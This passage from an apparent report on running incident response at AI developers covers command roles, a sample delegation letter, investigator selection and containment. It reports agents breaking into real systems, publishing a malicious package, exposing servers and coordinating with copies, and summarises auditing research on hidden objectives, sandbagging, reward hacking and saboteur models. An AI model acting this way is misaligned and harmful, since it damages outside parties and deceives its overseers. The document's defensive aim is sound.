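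| Safety officer | Looks for ways in which the response itself could do harm | Forbidding or stopping any risky step | Nobody, though the commander can lift the ban in writing |
| Lawyer | Works out what the company must do and by when | Ordering staff to keep documents, filing reports that the law requires | Commander, before any other contact with authorities |
| Communications officer | Answers customers, staff and the press | Repeating facts that the commander has already cleared | Commander, before releasing anything new |
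| Liaison officer | Deals with other organisations in the response | Passing on details that an organisation needs to protect itself | Commander, before sharing transcripts or findings |

Under this scheme, junior staff can pause work, but only senior staff can restart it. Restarting needs more authority because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, as OpenAI found in July, while a mistaken pause usually just wastes some computing time.

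If all seven others reported to the commander, he would exceed the guideline of five direct reports. The CDC solved this with a deputy who handled its dealings with the outside world. At a developer, the lawyer, the communications officer and the liaison officer could report to a deputy, which leaves the commander with five direct reports: the deputy, the containment lead, the cause lead, the planning lead and the safety officer.

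In the invented investigation with twenty people, one head of operations ran both containment and the search for causes. That is reasonable on the first evening, when most of the work is containment. Once the model is contained, finding the cause becomes the larger job, and the person leading it should no longer report to the head of operations, whose main concern is machines and network access.

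### What executives keep for themselves

Wildfire agencies have long used a short letter, called a *delegation of authority*, to put an outside commander in charge of a fire. The official who manages the land, such as a forest supervisor or park superintendent, signs it when the outside team arrives. The letter lists what to protect first, sets limits on tactics and spending, and specifies when the commander must report back. The official remains responsible for the land and can withdraw the letter at any time.

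Executives at an AI developer can divide authority in the same way. They should keep the power to replace the commander and to make decisions that the company cannot reverse or that commit it well beyond the incident, such as deleting a model, withdrawing a product or publishing an account of what happened. They should give up the right to instruct responders directly. An executive who messages an engineer with a suggestion breaks unity of command, and the engineer will probably drop what she was doing.

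Executives need to know what is going on. At the CDC's operations centre, a giant screen displayed the director's "information needs" next to the news and maps of the outbreak. A list like this lets executives ask questions without interrupting anyone.

A chief executive could sign something like the following.

> To the incident commander: You are in charge of the response to this incident until I end this delegation in writing. You may call on any employee, and no manager may take that person back without your agreement. You may pause any evaluation, training run or internal use of a model. If a pause is likely to cost more than $5 million, pause first and tell me within an hour. You may disconnect any model, machine or account and lock away any model's weights, but you may not delete weights or records. You may, without my permission, warn any organisation that our models may have harmed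 and tell it what it needs to know to protect itself. The general counsel will make every report that the law requires, and nobody may delay one. Public statements need my approval. You may restart work that you paused as a precaution once the cause lead and the safety officer have cleared it. Only I can approve restarting the model under investigation or any model derived from it, and I will first ask for written advice from our safety advisers. Report to me at 08:00 and 20:00. If you need my decision and cannot reach me or my deputy within 15 minutes, take the more cautious course, and I will support you.

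Lawyers are most likely to resist the clause on warnings. A warning can look like an admission of fault, and the company may not yet be sure that its model was responsible. But waiting would mostly harm the other organisation, whose passwords may be in use at that moment. The letter therefore limits what the commander may disclose but lets them disclose it at any time.

The $5 million figure is arbitrary, and each company will have to choose its own. A commander who has to find an executive before pausing an expensive run is likely to wait, and expensive runs tend to involve the most capable models. Under the letter, the commander therefore pauses the run first and makes the phone call afterwards.

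Executives should agree on the text in advance, leaving only the commander's name and the date blank. This lets them resolve any objections to a clause before an incident occurs.

### How often people confuse their roles

Role confusion is among the most common complaints about emergency responses. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* analysed 32 after-action reports on the H1N1 pandemic and hurricanes, all of which discussed emergency operations centres, where agencies coordinate a response. The reports contained 179 statements about things that had gone wrong, which the researchers sorted into fifteen themes. Confusion over roles and responsibilities was the largest theme, with 23% of the statements, followed by failure to use the incident command system (17%) and difficulty in producing consistent situation reports (14%).

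Most of the confusion was mundane. Of the statements about roles, 43% concerned people mixing up tasks and functions, 19% concerned responders who did not know their own role well, and 14% concerned sections whose duties overlapped. In a few cases the agency had put new staff in supervisory positions, or people had swapped roles without telling anyone.

These figures measure how often reviewers mentioned a problem, which may have little to do with how much harm it caused. The second theme also assumes that a response should use ICS, so it cannot count as evidence for the system. But the finding about roles fits with other work. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* identified the lack of a unified command system as one of the main challenges in national responses to health emergencies between 2016 and 2019.

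When responders failed to use ICS, the after-action reports usually gave lack of training as the reason (68% of those statements). But a more recent German study, *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* (Ries, von der Forst and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training does not remove the confusion. It examined a table-top exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital, in which staff talked through a simulated crisis on two days in May 2025, in sessions of four and a half hours. The 23 participants included physicians, engineers, IT staff, a lawyer, a press spokesperson and a cook. All had attended training on roles and procedures beforehand, and nearly all had some earlier contact with the hospital's command system. The researchers observed the exercise and then interviewed 19 participants.

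Some roles were still missing or unclear, some people held two at once, and participants were unsure who could decide what. They also often stayed in their everyday roles when they should have switched to their crisis roles. This seems very likely to happen at an AI developer. An alignment researcher who is supposed to keep the timeline will start reading transcripts instead, because that is her usual work and she is good at it.

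One participant in Heidelberg valued the jackets that showed each person's role, because they let people recognise what someone did without knowing their name. A remote team can do the same by adding each person's role to their display name in the chat.

The Heidelberg study covers one hospital and a simulated crisis, and it has no comparison group. Members of the unit that designed and ran the exercise also helped to study it, which they acknowledge. Ries and colleagues did not count how often each problem came up, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of confusion occur than of how common they are.

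### Does the system suit experts?

Scholars disagree about how far ICS can be applied beyond firefighting. Its supporters argue that a strict structure makes a temporary organisation more flexible, mainly by letting it grow in modules. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, organisation researchers whom Ansell and Keller quote, described a huge California wildfire that shows the system at its best. Three minutes after the first call, about 65 people were on their way, and within 80 minutes there were more than 950. The response eventually included more than 7,000 firefighters from 458 agencies in 12 states. It also took on evacuations, medical aid and hazardous materials, which were not part of the original job.

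Donald Moynihan, who studied the system's use in several American emergencies, argued that it usefully combines a chain of command with a network of organisations that have to cooperate. Ansell and Keller agree, but point out that most of its principles are hierarchical. For *The structure of effective governance of disaster response networks*, researchers asked 25 of America's most highly qualified wildfire commanders about relationships within a response and used the answers to model an ideal network. This is a good way to learn what experienced commanders believe, but it does not test whether responses based on this model turn out better.

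Buck and colleagues are more sceptical. They concluded from their nine disasters that ICS is a partial solution that works best when the people using it already belong to a community, the demands on them are routine, and there is little emergence. Emergence is disaster researchers' term for the new groups and improvised ways of working that arise during a disaster. They predicted that the federal government's attempt to make ICS a general principle of disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

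Jensen and Waugh went further and questioned whether anyone knew enough to recommend the system. They found little evidence that it solves common problems or that responders consistently use it as designed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, all 12 health departments studied in *The epidemiology and surveillance response to pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* adopted ICS during the pandemic, but only one reported sticking to it strictly. Most used it on and off and often went back to their everyday structure. If this is typical, a study that compares agencies with and without ICS may be comparing two groups that behave in much the same way.

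An AI developer only partly meets Buck and colleagues' conditions. Its staff share an employer, a chat system and a set of tools, which is more than fire crews from 458 agencies have in common. Its security and infrastructure engineers also routinely handle alerts and outages, and are used to shutting down runs and revoking credentials. ICS therefore suits containment rather well, but explaining why a model began to cooperate with its copies is not routine for anyone.

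Emergence, in which outsiders organise themselves to help, is low at first because they have no access to the developer's systems. It increases once the incident is public. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, for example, had organised themselves, and no commander at OpenAI could have assigned them a task.

### How the CDC turned the structure round

The CDC's problem resembles the harder half of an AI investigation, because the agency mostly produces knowledge and leaves treatment and vaccination to others. It tried several ways of organising its responses within a decade. For the SARS outbreak of 2003, it started with nine teams of experts, each reporting to a central leadership team. The leaders ended up overseeing fifteen teams and several ad hoc groups. The CDC tried ICS after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but its staff were not used to it and it caused confusion.

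In April 2009 the CDC began its H1N1 response with the standard structure, in which subject-matter experts were a unit inside the planning section. By late August it had reorganised the experts into five task forces that reported directly to the incident manager, and had made operations, planning, logistics and finance support functions under a chief of staff. It made these changes partly because of the volume of incoming information and partly because the vaccine experts had to start planning at once.

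Under the new arrangement, former military planners helping the CDC complained that "scientists do not like to plan" and were reluctant to commit to a course of action on uncertain information. They described a physician who said that too many meetings settled nothing. Everyone agreed with the physician, and agreed again at the next meeting. The planning unit existed to force decisions, but by November it was fairly inactive and mostly answered questions from the two people at the top.

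Research staff at an AI developer may well have the same habit, since caution about unproven explanations is part of their job, but a commander has to decide anyway. Participants in Heidelberg found it useful to separate gathering information, structuring it and deciding, and to accept what they called 80% decisions, made with enough information to act but not all of it. That standard is high enough for a pause, which the company can reverse, but would be low for a restart.

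Ansell and Keller conclude that the CDC adapted the system successfully. Their study drew on two researchers who worked inside the agency in late 2009, sat in on daily meetings and read internal plans. A senior staff member told them that the earlier approach had been "too ad hoc". But most of the account comes from a researcher in a single unit, and the study did not measure whether the new structure led to faster or better guidance. The case shows that an expert organisation can run ICS in a modified form for months, which some public health officials had doubted.

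This suggests that a developer should start with the standard structure and, within days, make the search for causes its main task, with containment, records and logistics supporting it.

### What developers have published

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to say who would be in command.

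In its August report, OpenAI wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour). OpenAI is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing response plan. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and clarify who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration.

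This covers nearly everything in the delegation letter above, but the public plan lacks a commander. It lists the teams that must take part without settling who decides when two of them disagree. In its account of its July response, OpenAI does not say who was in charge either, only that teams from across the company reported regularly to executive leadership. It may well have appointed someone without mentioning it.

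Some of the rights already exist at OpenAI, where staff paged about the most severe alerts may end the experiments concerned. Restarting has been much harder since at least July. Each type of work needs its own clearance, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically.

Two bodies above the response team reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Neither is suited to running a response at five on a Sunday morning, but the advisory group is an obvious source of written advice on a restart.

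The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, proposes a different arrangement. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their business, and extends existing American guidance on cybersecurity incidents. It grades a system on how well staff can observe what it is doing and how precisely they can control it. Staff who can control a system but not observe it will tend to shut down more than necessary because they cannot locate the fault.

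The proposal puts executives such as the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer in charge of preparation. In the future it describes, software would handle much of the response. An "AI as an Incident Judge" would infer what caused an incident, choose the smallest measure that contains it and instruct the system to carry it out. This is still a concept, and the AI Safety Institute illustrates it with imagined scenarios.

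An AI judge would also need defined decision rights. It could reasonably have the same power to stop things as the containment lead, since software can act within seconds. Its tendency to choose the smallest possible measure suits a company whose call-centre assistant has started offering free returns, but is riskier for a frontier developer that does not yet know how far a problem extends, because stopping too much in the first hour usually does less harm than stopping too little. The commander should therefore be able to widen any measure the judge chooses, and the judge should not be able to restart anything.

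### Which department should command

The security team is the natural candidate because it has people on call around the clock, practises on real incidents, and already has the access needed to cut off a machine. But it may treat strange model behaviour as an ordinary break-in, much as OpenAI did in its response on 5 July.

Researchers would be more likely to notice what is odd about the behaviour, but few of them have led an emergency or expect to be called at night. The team that trained the model also has a schedule to keep and naturally wants its model cleared, so if a researcher commands, it should be one from another team. A response led by experts can also sprawl, as the CDC's did with its fifteen SARS teams.

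A standing investigation unit would have both practice and some knowledge of models, and it could be more independent of both departments. It would also cost more. Filling one seat around the clock takes at least five full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. For comparison, the AI Safety Institute cites an estimate that conventional incident response takes 10–15% of cybersecurity budgets. The unit would also need enough small incidents to stay in practice. A developer with thousands of training environments and a steady flow of alerts probably has enough, but a smaller company may not.

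Unified command lets several organisations set one list of objectives together. It exists because a fire can burn across federal, state and private land, where no single official has authority over the others. Buck and colleagues reviewed disasters in which agencies integrated their commands, such as the Oklahoma City bombing and the attack on the Pentagon, and others in which they never did, such as the attack on the World Trade Center. Ansell and Keller's summary is that unified command is more likely to work when responders have trained in ICS and the incident has a clear boundary. It may be the right choice when two companies are responding to the same agents. Within one company, a chief executive has authority over both security and research, so unified command is mostly a way to avoid choosing between them.

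Most large developers would probably do best with a roster of commanders from several departments and a small permanent staff to train them. At the CDC, a few people similarly keep the emergency system ready and teach it to colleagues. When a serious event occurs, staff from across the agency fill the posts, and the permanent staff may take a secondary role. A developer's first commanders would come mostly from security and infrastructure, where people get the most practice. They may miss things, so the company should require an alignment researcher as cause lead from the first hour whenever a model's behaviour is unexplained.

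In the invented case, the rostered commander is an infrastructure manager who has led the response to a dozen outages but has never trained a model. He takes command at 18:20 and appoints an alignment researcher as cause lead. The evaluation owner joins her team, reports only to her, and has to explain 19 flagged transcripts.

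## Choosing the investigators

The evaluation owner wanted a team of eight, and three are now at work: the commander, the cause lead and herself. The other five should bring skills these three lack, and some should have had no part in building the model or the test.

### The skills a team needs

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of what each method contributed to an investigation of this kind. In four cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside company, Claude models broke into real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

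An evaluation designer would examine the test first. None of the prompts stated which systems were out of bounds, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Flaws like these can make a model look more malicious than it is.

Reading transcripts well is harder than it sounds and requires comparing a model's reasoning with its actions. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet around them as simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Several times, when Claude Mythos 5 encountered signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its next step would work whether or not it was.

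Eliciting behaviour means setting up conditions that bring out what a model tends to do. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. Mythos 5 carried on much as before when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Another model, which had broken off its attack in the original incident, kept going in most of the reruns.

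Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, contributed less. It gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. Training-data tracing did not reveal a single root cause either, but it showed that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which makes it less likely that the training tasks directly rewarded such reasoning.

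Infrastructure forensics means working out from logs what ran where. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found them only in August, while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included the fourth incident. Someone who knew where the company keeps every log might have noticed the gap earlier.

A security engineer traces the damage outside the company. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that the model had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

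Finally, the team needs someone who knows the affected product, because tests often run without the product's safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, while those in its coding tool would have blocked two. Product staff also hear from customers, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

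Fewer than eight people can cover the eight skills, since a good alignment researcher can usually both read transcripts and elicit behaviour. The team also does not need every skill on the first evening. Logs may be lost overnight, but interpretability and training-data tracing can generally wait until morning.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

Researchers test investigative methods with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and to conceal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

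People cannot play the same game twice, so Anthropic researchers later gave it to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they report that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. A team that could only chat with this model would probably have been at a serious disadvantage, although agents are imperfect stand-ins for human investigators. The agents also tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as people do.

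Looking inside the model helped less when Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. An agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but made results slightly worse with those trained more strongly against confessing.

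Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model regularly faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool pointed towards programming-contest problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about code. Someone has to recognise what a clue means, so a person who has seen many kinds of failure may be more useful than an expert in one tool.

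Human investigators can do badly even with plenty of time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave three or four people 160 person-hours, or about four working days per model, to judge five models, two of which concealed their abilities in tests. They judged only one correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended deploying was concealing its abilities. Measurements of the models' internal activity would have improved their predictions, but they did not trust the method enough to use it. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly. An interpretability researcher who knows when to trust such measurements might have helped.

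In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person had two hours to find three saboteurs among five models, and judged all five correctly. An automated auditor had already tested the models, but its own results exposed only one saboteur. He caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. He had practice from similar work in Anthropic's real audits, and nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide.

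The two experiments used different models and methods, but both suggest that adding investigators is not a good way to deal with a model that conceals its behaviour. Better access may help more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, depending on the task. If no interpretability researcher is available, the team may be able to compensate by running more tests.

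### People who built the model or the test

In the invented case, the evaluation owner and the model's training team have opposing interests in the outcome. If the 19 flagged runs are real, her test has worked and the training team's model has a problem. If the scoring program is faulty, she has called in seven colleagues because of her own mistake. The two biases may not cancel out, because the training team outnumbers her.

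Both also know things that nobody else can supply at short notice, such as which instructions changed last week or which training runs produced the model. The company can use them as full members of the team, as witnesses, or as advisers with no say in which explanations the team tests or what it concludes.

Making the evaluation owner a full member of the team is the fastest arrangement, but people seldom suggest their own carelessness as an explanation. Treating her as a witness, whom the team interviews without showing her its other evidence, protects the conclusions better. But the team then has to arrange an interview to ask a question she could answer in a minute, and she may start to choose her words carefully. If she is an adviser, she sits with the team and answers questions all night, while others decide whether her answers are correct.

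Her role should depend on the task. For containment, she should be a full member, because everyone wants the model stopped and others can check that it has stopped. In the search for causes, she should be an adviser who does a full share of the work. When the company later reviews its own conduct, she should be a witness. The training team should have the same status as her in each task. The investigating team should also include at least one training engineer who did not work on this model.

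During its April freeze, Anthropic similarly asked the owners of training environments to test and repair their own work, but a repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training. Outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped to validate the key findings of OpenAI's investigators, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Irregular, which had built the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, ran a parallel investigation, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Two investigations are useful if somebody compares them, but each company had a reason to look for the fault in the other's work. Anthropic's first explanation, which stressed the environment, also put less blame on its model. Anthropic attributes the mistake in that explanation to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and that may well be the full reason.

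Outsiders have conflicts of interest too. METR took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Every investigator could disclose at the start, in two sentences, what they built and what they stand to lose.

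### Working with near-strangers

Most of the eight have probably never worked together. Hospital emergency departments face this problem at every change of shift. *Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) is a study of one department that reorganised to deal with it.

Originally, any free nurse or doctor could take the next patient, and people often did not know whom they were working with. The hospital then divided the department into four "pods". Each had a senior doctor, one or two junior doctors and usually three nurses, who shared responsibility for their own queue of patients. The hospital assigned staff to pods more or less at random, and a pod's entire staff could change within five hours.

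Patients' time in the department fell by 40% after the hospital introduced the pods. Valentine and Edmondson based this on 42,595 provider-days, each covering one nurse's or doctor's work over 24 hours, from six months before the change to a year after it. But they studied a single hospital that had been performing unusually badly, and it introduced standardised procedures, computer alerts and training at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pods.

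Familiarity cannot explain the improvement, because some staff worked together for an hour before introducing themselves. Valentine and Edmondson credit a clear boundary, a small set of complementary roles and shared responsibility for a whole task. This suggests giving a small team formed in an hour its own channel and a complete question, such as whether the scoring program judged the 19 runs correctly. Having anyone take the next transcript from a shared pool would resemble the old emergency department.

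The pods also became rivals. Staff joked about "Pod Wars", and a nurse complained that pods had stopped helping each other. A commander should therefore watch for a containment team that is too busy to answer the cause team's questions.

It helps if team members have worked together before, though a company can't always arrange this. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, describe a study of 1,004 software projects with 11,376 employees at Wipro, an Indian company. They counted how often team members had worked together in the previous three years and adjusted for team size. When familiarity rose by 50%, defects fell by 19% and deviations from budget by 30%.

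A 50% increase can be quite small in practice. Suppose that in a team of eight, eight of the 28 pairs have worked together once. Replacing someone who has worked with none of the others with someone who has worked once with four of them raises the number to twelve, a 50% increase. Nobody should expect 19% fewer mistakes from this swap, but it has almost no downside if the two candidates are equally skilled.

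*Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) also found that experience in a role predicted better results, while years at the firm did not consistently predict them. A long-serving employee is therefore not automatically a good choice. *Unpacking Team Familiarity* found that working together in the same place helped more than working together remotely, which matters for companies with staff in several offices.

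These studies did not assign people to teams at random, and managers may keep teams together because they perform well. Huckman and Staats also warn that most of the research concerns fairly routine work, and that newcomers may bring fresh ideas to creative tasks. Containment is closer to that routine work. For the search for causes, two people who know each other and one outsider may work better than three people who all know each other.

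Huckman and Staats also cite research showing that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. This figure means little unless we know what share of all flights happen on a crew's first day together.

Strangers in an emergency have to trust one another before they have good reason to. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, called this *swift trust*. Without a shared history, people judge one another quickly from whatever information they have, much of which is the other person's role. The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier literature, so it does not measure how well such trust works. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* found in case studies that swift trust can form among people who work together only online, but is fragile.

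A commander can help team members judge each other quickly and more accurately by introducing each person in one line, with their role and the most relevant thing they have done. "Runs our log storage and handled the March outage" is more useful than a job title. Trust formed this quickly breaks easily, so people should say early when they will miss a deadline. Team members can trust a colleague to do her job and still check her explanation of the model.

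### How many people

Tripling a team from eight people to 24 multiplies the number of pairs by almost ten, from 28 to 276, because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If everyone talks to each of the others for five minutes a day, each person loses 35 minutes on the smaller team and nearly two hours on the larger one.

Team leads reduce this burden, but they take staff time away from investigating. With one supervisor for every five people, 20 investigators need four leads, and the leads need one person above them, so five of the 25 people spend much of their time managing.

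Taylor and colleagues' team had three or four people, METR's inquiry had three, and Treutlein and colleagues' audit needed only one person with an automated assistant. These examples don't establish an ideal size, but three or four investigators per question seems a sensible start. Adding people is most useful when there are more questions to investigate, because each question can go to a separate team.

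### A roster for the invented case

The commander fills the remaining five places as follows.

| Role | Person | Task this evening | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Infrastructure manager | Sets objectives, assigns people, briefs executives | Chief executive |
| Containment lead | Security engineer | Finds out what the model can reach and cuts off access | Commander |
| Log investigator | Infrastructure engineer | Saves the logs and looks for activity outside the test | Containment lead |
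| Cause lead | Alignment researcher | Chooses which explanations to test, reads transcripts | Commander |
| Test adviser | Evaluation owner | Explains the instructions and the scoring program | Cause lead |
| Independent evaluator | Evaluation designer from another team | Checks the scoring program and reads transcripts | Cause lead |
| Training investigator | Training engineer from another model's team | Lists copies of the model, then reads transcripts | Cause lead |
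| Planning and records lead, also safety officer | Programme manager from security | Keeps the timeline, stops risky steps | Commander |

Nobody has more than three direct reports, so there is room to add people. Three people who built neither the test nor the model can read transcripts. If two of them separately read each of the 19 flagged transcripts, at 20 minutes a reading, the work takes 12 hours and 40 minutes in total, or a little over four hours each. This fits within the six hours the evaluation owner budgeted, with little to spare.

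Several people are on call at home. A member of the model's training team answers questions about how the company trained it. The model is unreleased, so the "affected product" is whatever internal tools use it, and an engineer from the team that uses it most can explain what it has access to. The lawyer and the communications officer join if the model has touched anything outside the company. If the 19 runs turn out to be real, an interpretability researcher and a training data specialist start in the morning.

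### What it costs to borrow people

The people most useful to an investigation are usually the ones their own teams can least spare. If only two people understand a system, the commander should avoid taking both, because the second has to keep it running and may be needed for the next shift. The security team also has to keep enough people on call to handle an unrelated alert.

Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026 is the largest published example of a frontier developer borrowing staff from its other teams. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort was not an investigation, and it began before Anthropic found its July incidents.

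Anthropic has not published what this cost. If the 150 engineers were away for ten 40-hour weeks, at the $300 an hour assumed for the invented case, their time alone was worth $18 million. The delayed features may have cost more. Anthropic says that the effort, despite its size, missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the incidents had occurred.

Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. An investigation can set similar criteria for each borrowed person. The training engineer, for example, could return to her own team once she has listed every copy of the model, a second person has checked the list, and the cause lead has no more transcripts for her to read. Her manager can then plan around a defined task and is less likely to keep asking when she will return.

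## The first day: stopping harm, keeping evidence and dividing the work

By 18:20 the evaluation owner has paused her test, but other teams are still using the model. The records of the 50 runs are on machines that delete old files automatically. The new commander must contain the model and save the evidence before he knows whether anything is wrong with it.

### Stopping the model and saving the records

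An agent's model usually runs on one set of servers, while the commands it writes run on a separate test machine. Stopping the model prevents new commands, but programs the agent has already started may keep running. For example, OpenAI says that in one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server on its test machine reachable from the public internet. The containment lead should therefore stop the model, isolate the test machines from every network, and then look for anything the agent left elsewhere, such as accounts, uploaded files and scheduled tasks.

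Meanwhile, the records lead has someone copy the most perishable evidence first. Working memory is lost when a machine switches off, and temporary files may be deleted when a job ends. If the model is still in training, it may behave differently the next day, and a label such as "latest" may point to another version by the next week. The team should therefore securely store a copy of the exact weights that produced the 50 runs.

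The team also needs to record the configuration, meaning everything besides the model that shaped a run: the prompts, tools, network rules, disabled safeguards and version of the scoring program. It should take these from the runs themselves, because what a run received can differ from what its designers intended. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that at the AI Security Institute (AISI), some agents attempting the harder of two challenges had the prompt for the easier one.

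### When containment destroys evidence

Nearly every way to contain a model can also destroy something that investigators need.

| Containment step | What it can destroy | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a test machine | Working memory, including running programs and open connections | The frozen machine, with its memory and disk |
| Revoking a credential | The team's own way into an account that the agent used | A list of the account's files and recent logins |
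| Rebuilding a server | Logs, planted files and messages between agents | A copy of the disk |
| Removing an agent's public posts | The text, the times and other people's replies | Screenshots and the website's own records |
| Retraining or deleting the model | The behaviour itself | The weights |

Freezing the machine often avoids the conflict. Many test machines are virtual (simulated by software on a larger computer), so an engineer can suspend one with its memory intact and copy it later.

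Sometimes there is no time for this. The containment lead wants the machine off immediately, and the records lead wants ten minutes to copy it. Both have good reasons, so the commander decides, and a default helps. If the model can still affect people or systems outside the test, the team stops it at once and accepts the loss of evidence. Once that danger has passed, nobody wipes, rebuilds or deletes anything until the records lead has confirmed that a copy exists and opens.

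Developers have little reason to keep a misbehaving model running just to learn what it is trying to do, as security teams sometimes do with intruders. They already record the model's actions and can restart it later from a saved point with simulated tools. Well-meant repairs can also destroy evidence. If the evaluation owner corrects the scoring program at 19:00 without keeping the old version, nobody can check how that version flagged the 19 runs.

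### The first briefing

American emergency services use a standard form, ICS 201, to brief people as they arrive. It has space for a map, significant events, objectives, current actions, and the people and equipment on hand or on order (FEMA, *ICS Form 201, Incident Briefing*). The first commander fills it in for her successor and adds a more detailed oral briefing (FEMA, *ICS-201*). The form occasionally also serves as the first incident action plan until somebody takes on planning (FEMA, *ICS Form 201, Incident Briefing (Continued)*).

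Organisations adapt the form to their own needs. NCTCOG's *Incident Briefing (ISM 201)* (2020), from a regional council of governments in Texas, includes a place for legal counsel, which an AI developer will also want. The version below shows what the evaluation owner and the records lead might have written by 18:45. It adds rows for an AI model incident, covering what people have observed and what nobody knows yet.

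| Part of the form | Entry at 18:45 |
|---|---|
| Map | Diagram of the test machines, the scoring program and the internal tools that use the model, with unknown connections in red |
| Significant events | 17:10, scoring program flags 19 of 50 runs. 17:35, evaluation owner pauses the test and declares an incident. 18:20, infrastructure manager takes command. 18:30, he pauses all internal use of the model |
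| Observed | The program recorded forbidden actions in 19 runs. The evaluation owner has read a few of the transcripts |
| Not known | Whether the flags are correct, how many copies of the model exist, what they can reach |
| Objectives | By 20:00, confirm that no copy of the model has network access. By 21:00, copy all logs due for deletion at midnight. By 23:30, have a first answer on each possible explanation |
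| Current actions | Security engineer traces what the model can reach. Infrastructure engineer copies logs. Nobody reruns the test |
| Organisation | Commander; containment lead with one investigator; cause lead with three people; records lead, also safety officer |
| People | Eight at work. On call at home: product engineer, a member of the model's training team, communications officer |
| Legal counsel | On call at home |

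"The model ignored its instructions" does not belong under observations, because the scoring program may be wrong. If the phrase gets into the first briefing, people will repeat it, and it will be in a message to the chief executive by morning.

The briefing should take about ten minutes. The commander reads out the form, and each lead repeats their objective in their own words. This feels slightly silly among colleagues, but it exposes misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct. Later briefings, at changes of shift, need more detail.

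### How AISI responded on 28 July 2026

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. To see the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The agents could therefore reach the outside world without escaping from anything.

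On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, its staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

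SC Media lists the suspended models as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later attributed harmful actions to only two of them, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The wider suspension was still sensible because nobody had yet read the other runs.

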